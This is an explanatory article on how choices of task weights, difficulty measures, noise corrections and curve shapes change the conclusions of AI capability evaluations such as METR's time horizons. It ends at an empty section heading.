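# Testing whether AI evaluation conclusions survive different adjustments for task difficulty and time

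## What adjustment means and how it can change a conclusion

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how much risk it poses. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score its attempts and report a result, such as the share of tasks it solved. They usually want to compare that result with one from an earlier system, a rival's system or a group of people, but the two results seldom come from the same conditions. One system may have faced harder tasks, had more computing power or come out a year later. Adjustment is the statistical step meant to remove the effects of such differences before evaluators compare the results.

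Epidemiologists have long adjusted for age. Two Australian health surveys from 2004–05 found higher rates of circulatory disease among Indigenous Australians than in the general population in every age band over 24. But the overall rate was lower among Indigenous Australians, 12% against 18%, because their population was younger. Applying each population's age-specific rates to the same standard age structure removes the effect of this age difference, but someone has to choose which age structure to use.

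Adjusting an AI evaluation requires the same kinds of choices, and more of them. Two competent analysts can choose differently and draw different conclusions from the same data. To check for this, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which means re-estimating the same quantity under other reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds.

### Why raw success rates mislead

A raw success rate is successes divided by attempts. It depends on the system, and also on everything the evaluator decided about the test.

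The mix of tasks matters most obviously. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 software and research tasks and then ran AI systems on the same set. The longer a task took people, the less often the AI systems solved it. In that set 66 tasks take a person 30 seconds or less, so a system that attempted all 170 would post a much higher percentage than the same system on the other 104. Difficulty becomes a confounder when the mix differs between the systems compared. (A confounder is something other than the difference under study that also affects the result and is unevenly spread between the things compared.)

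Results also depend on the budget, which is the time, tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), attempts or money that a system or person may use on a task. Suppose a system solves a task on 30% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in three tries 66% of the time, while an equally able rival with one try would succeed only 30% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, according to a reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, of data from METR, the research nonprofit where Kwa and West did their study. A system's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a model that assumed independent runs predicted about 60%. Extra attempts therefore raise the chance of success by less than the simple formula implies, and an analyst who wants to adjust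 for them has to estimate the actual increase.

Adjusting for release date can also change a conclusion. METR (2026) estimates that the length of task that leading systems can handle has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, a system released four months after its rival should handle tasks nearly twice as long, even if the two developers are equally good. Someone who compares the developers without adjusting for release date would credit the later one with the whole gap.

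### A constructed example

In this example with invented numbers, an old and a new system each attempt 100 tasks, but the evaluator gives the new system a harder test.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| New system | 19 of 20 (95%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

The raw rate falls by 31 points although the new system does better on both easy and hard tasks, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Adjustment applies each system's two rates to the same mix of tasks. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the old system scores 50% and the new one 62.5%, so the 31-point fall becomes a 12.5-point gain.

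The data give no reason to weight easy and hard tasks equally, though. The new system's advantage is 5 points on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, so if *w* is the share of easy tasks, its overall advantage is 5*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 − 15*w*. That is 8 points on the old system's mix (*w* = 0.8) and 17 on the new system's mix (*w* = 0.2). Across all possible mixes, it ranges from 5 to 20 points. An analyst can safely report that the new system is better, but not by how much, because the size of the advantage depends on the mix.

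If the new system fails two more of its 20 easy tasks, its easy rate falls to 85%. It is then 5 points worse than the old system on easy tasks and still 20 points better on hard ones, so the difference becomes 20 − 25*w*. On an equal mix, the new system is 7.5 points ahead, a smaller gain than before. The difference is zero at *w* = 0.8 and negative above that. When nine in ten tasks are easy, the new system is 2.5 points behind. The old system's test had *w* = 0.8, so an analyst who took that test as the standard, which is a natural choice, would report no change.

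In the first version, changing the mix affects only the size of the difference. In the second, it can also change the sign, which is one kind of reversal. A reversal occurs when a change in the analysis changes the sign of an effect, the order of a ranking, or whether a result meets a threshold. The two versions differ by two failed tasks, and a reader who saw only the equal-mix results, 12.5 and 7.5, would have no reason to treat them differently.

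Which mix is right depends on what the analyst wants to know. An estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. "The difference in success rate on the requests that customers send" is an estimand, and it lets the analyst find *w* by counting. "Which system is better" is not specific enough to be one. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, covering the data, the difficulty measure, the statistical model and the scoring rule. The headline specification is the one whose result appears as the main finding. Some disagreements between specifications are about how best to estimate an agreed quantity. Others arise because analysts are estimating different quantities without noticing, and more data will not settle those. Nguyen and Fithian apply this point to task weights, noting that choosing them amounts to choosing which distribution of problems to average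 over.

### The time horizon, and three meanings of "time"

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, builds an adjustment for task difficulty into a single number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a skilled person needs to finish tasks that an AI system is expected to complete half the time. The version in use since January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time and use an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system makes about six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its success to the human times. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. The suite has too few tasks difficult enough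 for the strongest systems of 2026, and METR describes horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the update as adding far longer and more open-ended tasks.

The horizon is expressed in human completion time, which is used as a measure of task difficulty. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the system can work alone for five hours. METR notes that, on tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. Human completion time also depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code,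 so the same issue could count as one hour of difficulty or as ten.

The time a system or person is allowed, or actually uses, is a separate matter. It can be a condition of the test, as when METR stops an agent at a token and time limit. It can also be a result, as in many uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI changes what people achieve or how long they take. The time horizon does not adjust for how long the AI ran. METR does not publish running times because they vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the agent's set-up. Nguyen and Fithian also leave running times out of their reanalysis.

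The third meaning is calendar date. "The horizon doubles every seven months" relates human working time to the systems' release dates. Those dates aren't used to estimate any system's horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the dates only determine each point's position on the chart.

Matching two systems on human completion time adjusts only for task difficulty. One system may still have run ten times as long as the other, and it may also be a year newer.

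### The kinds of claim an evaluation can make

"The system improved" can mean several things, and a change of specification may overturn one of those claims without affecting another. METR's January 2026 update is an example. METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, moved to new testing software, and re-estimated 14 systems, publishing old and new horizons side by side for seven of them. The table uses those January figures, which predate a correction METR made in March. The ratios are calculated from those figures, and the two-hour threshold is invented, since METR set none.

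| Claim | What it asserts | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | How capable one system is | GPT-5: 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Ranking | Which system is ahead | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 | Same order |
| Difference | How far ahead it is | Opus 4.5 at 2.1 times GPT-5 | 1.5 times |
| Rate of growth | How fast capability rises | Doubling every 196 days since 2019 | 196 days |
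| Acceleration | Whether the rise has sped up | Doubling every 109 days since 2024 | 89 days |
| Threshold | Whether a system has crossed a line | o3 at 94 minutes, under two hours | 121 minutes, over |

All seven systems stayed in the same order. GPT-5's level rose by 55%, the level of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank. The long-run doubling time did not change, partly because METR could not rerun the systems from before 2023 and carried their old estimates into the new trend. Over the years in which both suites have their own data, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

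Levels are more fragile than growth rates. If every human time in the suite were twice as long, every horizon would double, but the ratios between systems and the doubling time would not change. An error distorts the growth rate only if it differs between short and long tasks, or between early and late systems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had likewise written that they trusted the slope more than any one system's horizon.

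A scale only has to put systems in the right order to support a ranking, but claims about the size of an improvement require more. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that statements such as "a big leap" or "improving exponentially" require a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Claims of acceleration are especially sensitive to the choice of scale. If horizons measured at equal intervals of time are 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, progress is steady when counted in doublings but speeds up at each step when counted in hours gained. Both descriptions are correct, so an evaluator who reports acceleration has to state the units.

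METR's November 2026 study of the AI developer Anthropic shows that data can establish an acceleration without settling whether it has reached a given threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's central estimate that, since October 2025, scores on an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is above 1, so the acceleration is secure on this specification. Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The interval includes 2, so the scores don't settle whether Anthropic has reached that threshold.

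The choice of models also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added to the data. He grants that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

The threshold also counts only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, while the index rises for any reason. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can hardly check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In August, Anthropic had judged that its models were below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, reads the November findings as showing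 that the models have probably crossed it.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Published estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval. The interval describes sampling uncertainty, which is how much the estimate would change if the evaluator drew other tasks or runs in the same way and repeated the calculation. Readers tend to mistake this for the full range of uncertainty.

In the constructed example, the raw result is a fall of 31 points, and the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives an interval from a fall of 44 to a fall of 18. The adjusted result, a gain of 12.5 points, is far outside that interval. Ten times as many tasks in the same lopsided proportions would narrow the interval to a fall of between 27 and 35 points. The analyst would then be more confident in the raw result, even though it doesn't answer the intended question.

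METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recomputes the result each time. Kwa and colleagues redrew groups of related tasks, then tasks, then runs, 10,000 times. The resulting intervals are wide: for Claude Opus 4.5, METR first published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in a METR note that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

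But every one of those redraws uses the same rule for turning human attempts into a task length. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer, according to the same note, and redrawing would not reveal this difference. Redrawing also doesn't test the form of the fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, and some horizons, for systems in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The change of task suite also moved the estimate for one version of GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes, below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

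In their forecast of when horizons would reach a month of work, Kwa and colleagues at METR varied the task weights and one curve-fitting setting as well as the random noise. They warned that biases and alternative methods might matter more than anything they had varied.

Work outside AI evaluation gives some idea of how much conclusions can depend on analysis choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the same data and hypothesis. They produced many defensible analyses with meaningfully different conclusions, and instructing them to search for a particular result shifted the conclusions far more than giving them different prior beliefs did. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) re-estimated the findings of ten published papers under a total of 1,755 specifications. It counted a finding as surviving if the effect kept its published sign and stayed statistically significant.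 For one paper, all 216 specifications agreed with the published sign, but only 30% were also statistically significant, and the effect was about half its published size. For another, 95% kept the sign, but only 3% were also statistically significant.

Across the ten papers, signs survived more often than full conclusions, much as in the first version of the constructed example. In each of the eight papers where anything survived, a single analytical choice changed the survival rate by at least 15 percentage points. These percentages also depend on which alternatives the analyst includes, which *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) ranks as the most consequential decision in this kind of work.

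## Choosing and varying the measure of task difficulty

An analyst who wants to compare AI systems on equally difficult tasks first has to choose a measure of difficulty. Evaluators mostly use one of four: the time skilled people take, an expert's estimate of that time, the price of the work, or a value inferred from which AI systems succeed. These measures can give very different results for the same task, and every horizon or trend the analyst calculates depends on the choice.

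### What speaks for each measure

Timing people is the most direct method. It gives a unit that any reader understands, and the result doesn't depend on the AI systems under test. It also takes a lot of human time. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and still had to use estimates for 21 tasks.

Expert estimates cost little and are available even for tasks that nobody has finished, but their errors can distort a trend. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, which contractors sorted into bands by how long they estimated an engineer who had spent a few hours with the code would need. Kwa and colleagues timed people on six of these problems. The two from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours, as expected, but the four from the band below 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

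Six tasks are a small sample, but if estimates are about right for long tasks and far too low for short ones, they understate the horizons of weak systems, which solve mostly short tasks, but not those of strong systems. This makes growth look faster than it was. On METR's own tasks, the horizon rose about sixfold from Claude 3 Opus to o1, from 6.4 to 39 minutes. On SWE-bench Verified, using the estimated times, it rose about sixtyfold, from 50 seconds to 51 minutes. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. The two sets also contain different tasks, so the estimates may explain only part of the gap.

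An advantage of using labour cost to measure difficulty is that market prices are already recorded. SWE-Lancer, for example, consists of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with real payouts totalling over $1 million. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the jobs require much the same skills as other software benchmarks. METR recommended reporting the share of the money a system earns, or a plain average, instead of a "task value horizon".

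The remaining measure is latent difficulty, which analysts infer from the pattern of successes and failures. It needs no human workers and captures what is hard for AI systems, which may not be what takes people a long time.

### How METR turns human attempts into a task length

METR's contractors work in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues averaged the successful times using the geometric mean because human times vary roughly by ratios, and because it predicted AI success better than an ordinary average. For times of 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8, while the ordinary average is 5. For seven machine learning research tasks, people instead get eight hours and the task counts as eight hours long. An AI system succeeds on one of these tasks if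 it matches the average score of people who worked for about that long.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Suppose ten people try a task, and three finish in four hours while seven give up after six. The recorded length is four hours, although most of the group could not do the task in six. Dropping failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The bias should be largest for the longest tasks, because often fewer than half of the contractors complete them. Kwa and colleagues say they may be underestimating both the lengths of these tasks and the pace of AI progress.

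Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out partly because measuring how each task's success rate rises with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. Many failures also had causes that don't apply to AI systems. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to something easier. When Kwa and colleagues counted failures and calculated a horizon for the contractors, they got about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying people for up to eight hours a task. They consider that figure artificially low.

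One alternative is to divide the time a successful attempt takes by the success rate. If each attempt takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *p*, a person who keeps trying until one succeeds will need *t*/*p* hours on average. METR made this correction in its study of other domains. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use where people succeed 72% of the time, it lengthened every task by 38%, which does not change growth rates. Where success rates vary between tasks, the correction lengthens harder tasks more. A task that people complete 98% of the time becomes 2% longer, while one that they complete 10% of the time becomes ten times as long. METR did not apply the correction to its own suite because the failures there were unrepresentative.

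### Whose time counts

Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code to resolve the same issues, but this comparison covers only four pairs of timings. It is still informative because Kwa and colleagues also ran AI agents on those issues. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The easiest issue for a maintainer, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. The AI systems failed it in all of about 30 runs, which is unsurprising only if the task is rated by the contractor's time.

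METR's horizon describes the work of a skilled newcomer, so anyone interested in the work of experienced employees needs to estimate a different quantity. Most of METR's contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of relevant experience, which probably makes them faster than a typical engineer. But they are unfamiliar with the material, which makes them slower than an insider.

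Overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks proportionally more than that of long ones. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Five minutes of this overhead doubles the length of a five-minute task but adds about 1% to an eight-hour one.

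An analyst with several timings per task can test some of this directly. Kwa and colleagues recalculated their results using only the fastest person on each task, then only the slowest, and then only the contractors whose ability they trusted most. They describe the findings as largely robust, though they ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis. The checks also draw on only one pool of people, so they can't show how using a pool of insiders would have changed the results.

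### Noise in the lengths, and two ways to correct for it

In March 2026 METR estimated how much random error its task lengths contain. It treated each attempt as the true length multiplied by a random factor, and measured the spread on tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. On the same assumptions, averaging three successful attempts narrows that range to a factor of about 1.8. METR also tested expert estimates, using tasks whose length experts had estimated before anyone timed them. About 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length.

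These errors bias the horizon estimates rather than cancelling out. The tasks with the longest recorded times include more overestimates than underestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to end up in that group. A system strong enough to solve some of those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did, so its 50% horizon comes out too high. The 80% horizon tends to come out too low, because failing a long task whose recorded time is too short counts as failing a short one, which makes the system seem less reliable on short tasks.

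Nobody can remove the noise and look at the true lengths. But an analyst can add more noise, watch what happens, and work backwards. The name of this method, SIMEX, is short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR applied it as follows:

1. It estimated the noise already present. On a logarithmic scale the standard deviation is 0.78 for one timed attempt, 0.78/√*n* for the mean of *n* attempts, and 1.05 for an expert estimate.
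2. It multiplied the task lengths by further random factors, with a variance *λ* times that of the existing noise. At *λ* = 1 the lengths contain twice their original error variance. METR generated 200 noisy datasets for each value of *λ*. It left the very short tasks unchanged.
3. It recalculated the horizon on each dataset and fitted a curve, exp(*βλ*), to the ratio between the noisy horizon and the original one.
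4. It extended the curve back to *λ* = −1, where no error would remain. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−*β*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, the correction lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The final step is the weakest, because there are no data below *λ* = 0 and the result depends on the shape of the curve. In the simulations, adding as much noise as METR thinks is already present raised the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Undoing a 150% increase would take a 60% cut, so METR says it can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. The correction made little difference to the 50% horizon for systems older than Claude Opus 4.5. If the correction is right, noise has inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones, and so has exaggerated recent growth.

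A cruder adjustment is to cap task lengths. METR lowered every length above 8 hours to exactly 8 hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10 to 15%. METR thinks several tasks do take at least 8 hours, so the cap should remove exaggerated lengths without cutting far into genuine ones. The cap doesn't correct overestimates below 8 hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours even with the cap, and METR takes this as a sign that wild overestimates of long tasks are not producing the long horizons. However, those horizons are extrapolations, since no task in the capped data is longer than 8 hours.

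The two corrections could lead to different conclusions. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any system with a time horizon of at least eight hours, Opus 4.6 would meet that hypothetical threshold on METR's published figure and after capping, but not after SIMEX. The 36% is not a net correction, because SIMEX addresses only random error, and the omission of failed attempts shortens the estimated times for many of the same long tasks. METR lists accounting for those failures among the changes it had not yet made.

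### Where length says little about AI success

Even perfectly measured times would help only if task length predicted whether AI systems could do the task. In METR's suite it does, though imperfectly. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Among tasks of the same length, each additional sign was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. They chose signs they expected to trouble current systems, so the figure may overstate the effect. Success rates rose at similar speeds on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that ignoring messiness affects the level of a time horizon more than its growth. But the average task had only about three of the signs and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

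Tasks that take a human an hour can differ considerably in difficulty for an AI system once they fall outside software. METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks, many of which had only estimated task lengths. As of early 2025, horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

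METR also set a minimum standard for using a horizon. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video benchmarks fell below that standard. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. Irrelevant footage might have explained the weak relationship, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. These results discredit video length as a measure of difficulty, but they do not test human completion time, since someone who can skip through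 a video may answer much faster than it plays. METR found no human timings to test.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans took to answer a question appeared to predict GPT-4 Turbo's performance well but Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger model and had nearly saturated the benchmark. A measure of difficulty that works for the older systems in a trend can thus stop working for the newer ones.

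The largest challenge to using human time as a measure of difficulty comes from ordinary office work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of task from the US government's catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience reported how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the output without edits. Success fell only slightly with task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when the researchers analysed METR's data. From a starting success rate of 60%, those are falls of about 7 and 26 percentage points. In roughly half of the 22 job families, the change in success with task length was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

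Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, which almost every system solves, but excluding the shortest tasks only reduced its slope to 0.99. Errors in the reported times would also flatten the slope, but the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. METR's noise estimates imply a median error of about 1.7 for a timed attempt and 2.0 for an expert estimate, so the workers would have had to be far less accurate than METR's experts.

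Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while theirs are open-ended. Subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because their computing and mathematics jobs have a slope of 0.29, about the same as the overall figure. The format of the test may contribute. Every prompt contained all the necessary information, answers were limited to 700 words, and workers judged the text with no automatic check for correctness. If workers sometimes accepted bad answers and rejected good ones, success rates at both ends of the curve would move toward the middle and the curve would flatten.

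A flat curve also makes the doubling time a poor summary of progress. When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement greatly increases the length at which systems succeed 50% of the time. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the length of office task that systems could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's suite. Over the same period, success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to 70%. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly improvement in log-odds would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, and anyone comparing doubling times between domains should report the slopes too.

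### Difficulty learned from AI results

Where human times are missing or uninformative, an analyst can estimate difficulty from the AI systems' own results. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and task difficulties together. Its simplest member, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a system of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* as

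*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. Only the difference, *θ* − *b*, matters, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave these chances the same. A common extension multiplies *θ* − *b* by a discrimination value for each task, which measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The Rasch model assumes that this value is the same for all tasks.

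METR's horizon formula has a similar form, with the logarithm of human time in place of *b*. Kwa and colleagues preferred to set difficulty using an external measure, partly because with a latent scale, a change in one system's results can change another system's ability estimate.

Latent difficulty is also circular, because a task counts as difficult only if AI systems fail it. Even a week of human work counts as easy if most systems solve it. Success falls with latent difficulty almost by construction, so the data can't show that latent difficulty is a bad measure the way they did for video length. Growth in ability on this scale means that new systems solve tasks that older ones failed, but it doesn't show that those tasks are more demanding by any other standard. If no system solves a task, the data also give only a lower bound on its difficulty.

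*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by tying the latent scale to human time. It combines results from METR's 170 tasks with results from benchmarks in software, machine learning, professional work and cybersecurity, and fits the version of the model with a discrimination value for each task. On METR's tasks, latent difficulty had a close linear relationship with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. The paper uses this relationship to estimate how long people would take on tasks that nobody had timed.

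The estimates were fairly accurate when tested against human times that the conversion had not used. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92% were within a factor of two of the time the first human team took. However, Liu and colleagues had excluded every challenge that no AI system solved, so the test doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for the hardest ones. Liu and colleagues also found that the 50% horizon of leading systems doubles about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper.

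Liu and colleagues describe this as independent support for METR's trend, which it is in the sense that most of their benchmarks needed no new human timings. But the conversion from difficulty to hours comes entirely from METR's timings, so an error in them that grows with task length would change both the 2.26 and the doubling time. With a conversion of 1.8, for instance, the same growth in ability would give a doubling time of 8.3 months. The agreement is therefore better evidence about the AI results than about METR's human times.

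The choice of benchmarks can also reverse a ranking on a latent scale. Liu and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while a similar scale from the research organisation Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect the different mix of benchmarks caused the disagreement.

### Why a stable ranking is not enough

Two scales can rank systems in nearly the same order but give different distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026, version dated November 2026) provides an example. It studies how fast the price of AI falls when capability is held constant. It estimates the capability of 782 models on a latent scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, then relates list prices per token to capability and month between January 2025 and July 2026.

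Ten "anchor" benchmarks link older models to newer ones on this scale. In a preplanned audit, Zhu found that six of them behaved differently for models from different release years, even after he adjusted for ability. This could mean that developers had trained some models on the test questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu removed the six and estimated everything again. The ranking of the 496 models he could compare barely changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the estimated price decline changed much more.

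| How the analysis treats error in capability | Yearly decline, all ten anchors | Yearly decline, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The figures are annual declines in the logarithm of price, with 95% intervals. Regression calibration moves each uncertain capability estimate toward the average for models that went on sale in the same month. With this method, removing the anchors lowers the estimated decline from 0.75 to 0.35, or from about 53% a year to 30%. Plausible values are random draws from the range of capabilities that fit a model's scores. Using them reduces the estimated link between capability and price, and removing the anchors then lowers the decline only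 from 0.51 to 0.34. The interval for that change includes zero, so the method Zhu had committed to beforehand does not establish that removing the anchors has an effect.

The ranking could survive because a rank correlation compares only the order of the models, while Zhu's price index depends on the distances between them. Average list prices rose slightly over the period, so the index's whole decline comes from valuing the improvement in capability. Removing the anchors hardly changed that improvement, which stayed at about 1.5 standard deviations, but it roughly halved the extra price associated with each standard deviation, from 0.82 to 0.43 in logs under regression calibration.

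Zhu doesn't know which treatment of error is correct. He also used his own audit to choose which anchors to remove, so the drop can't confirm that they were faulty. In all six cells, the central estimate is a decline several times faster than the 0.07 a year he gets by following the prices of individual models.

Liu and colleagues checked the BRIDGE difficulty scale by deleting up to 70% of the results and fitting it again. The rank correlation with the original task difficulties stayed above 0.94. However, their six-month doubling time depends on the distances between difficulties, which a rank correlation doesn't test. Recalculating the conversion to human time and the doubling time on each reduced dataset would be a more direct check.

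## Choosing and varying the curve that links difficulty to success

Once every task has a difficulty value, an analyst has to turn hundreds of passes and failures into a single horizon. An AI system's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends on the curve that METR fits to the results. The shape of that curve is an assumption, and it matters most where tasks are scarce. It therefore matters most for the strongest systems, whose curves cross 50% near the upper end of the suite's range of task lengths.

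### The logistic curve and its two parameters

METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the probability that a system solves a task as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the system's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is 50%. The slope determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and with a slope of 0.7, it multiplies them by about 0.62.

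Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. At 80% it equals 1/4, so a system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.7, the 80% horizon is 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.7), or about 8 minutes.

These figures assume natural logarithms. Nguyen and Fithian write the same model with logarithms to base 2, so a slope of 0.7 on their scale is about 1 on METR's. Putting their 0.7 into the formula above would give 8 minutes instead of the correct 15.

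The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, including rates the data can't support. For the same 60-minute system, it puts the 99% horizon at 36 seconds with a slope of 1 and at 5 seconds with a slope of 0.7. According to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the method, measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no system could score above 98%, so every 99% horizon would be zero.

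METR fits the curve to each system's results separately by maximum likelihood, choosing the *h* and *β* that make those results most probable. The suite's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

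The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. If a system gets better at tasks it used to solve 20% of the time, the curve may flatten, which can lower the system's 80% horizon. METR wrote in January that a more flexible curve would be better. It had kept the logistic curve because it is easy to understand, the suite had too few tasks to support many more parameters, and reproducing the full analysis already takes about 300,000 fits.

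### The penalty that METR removed

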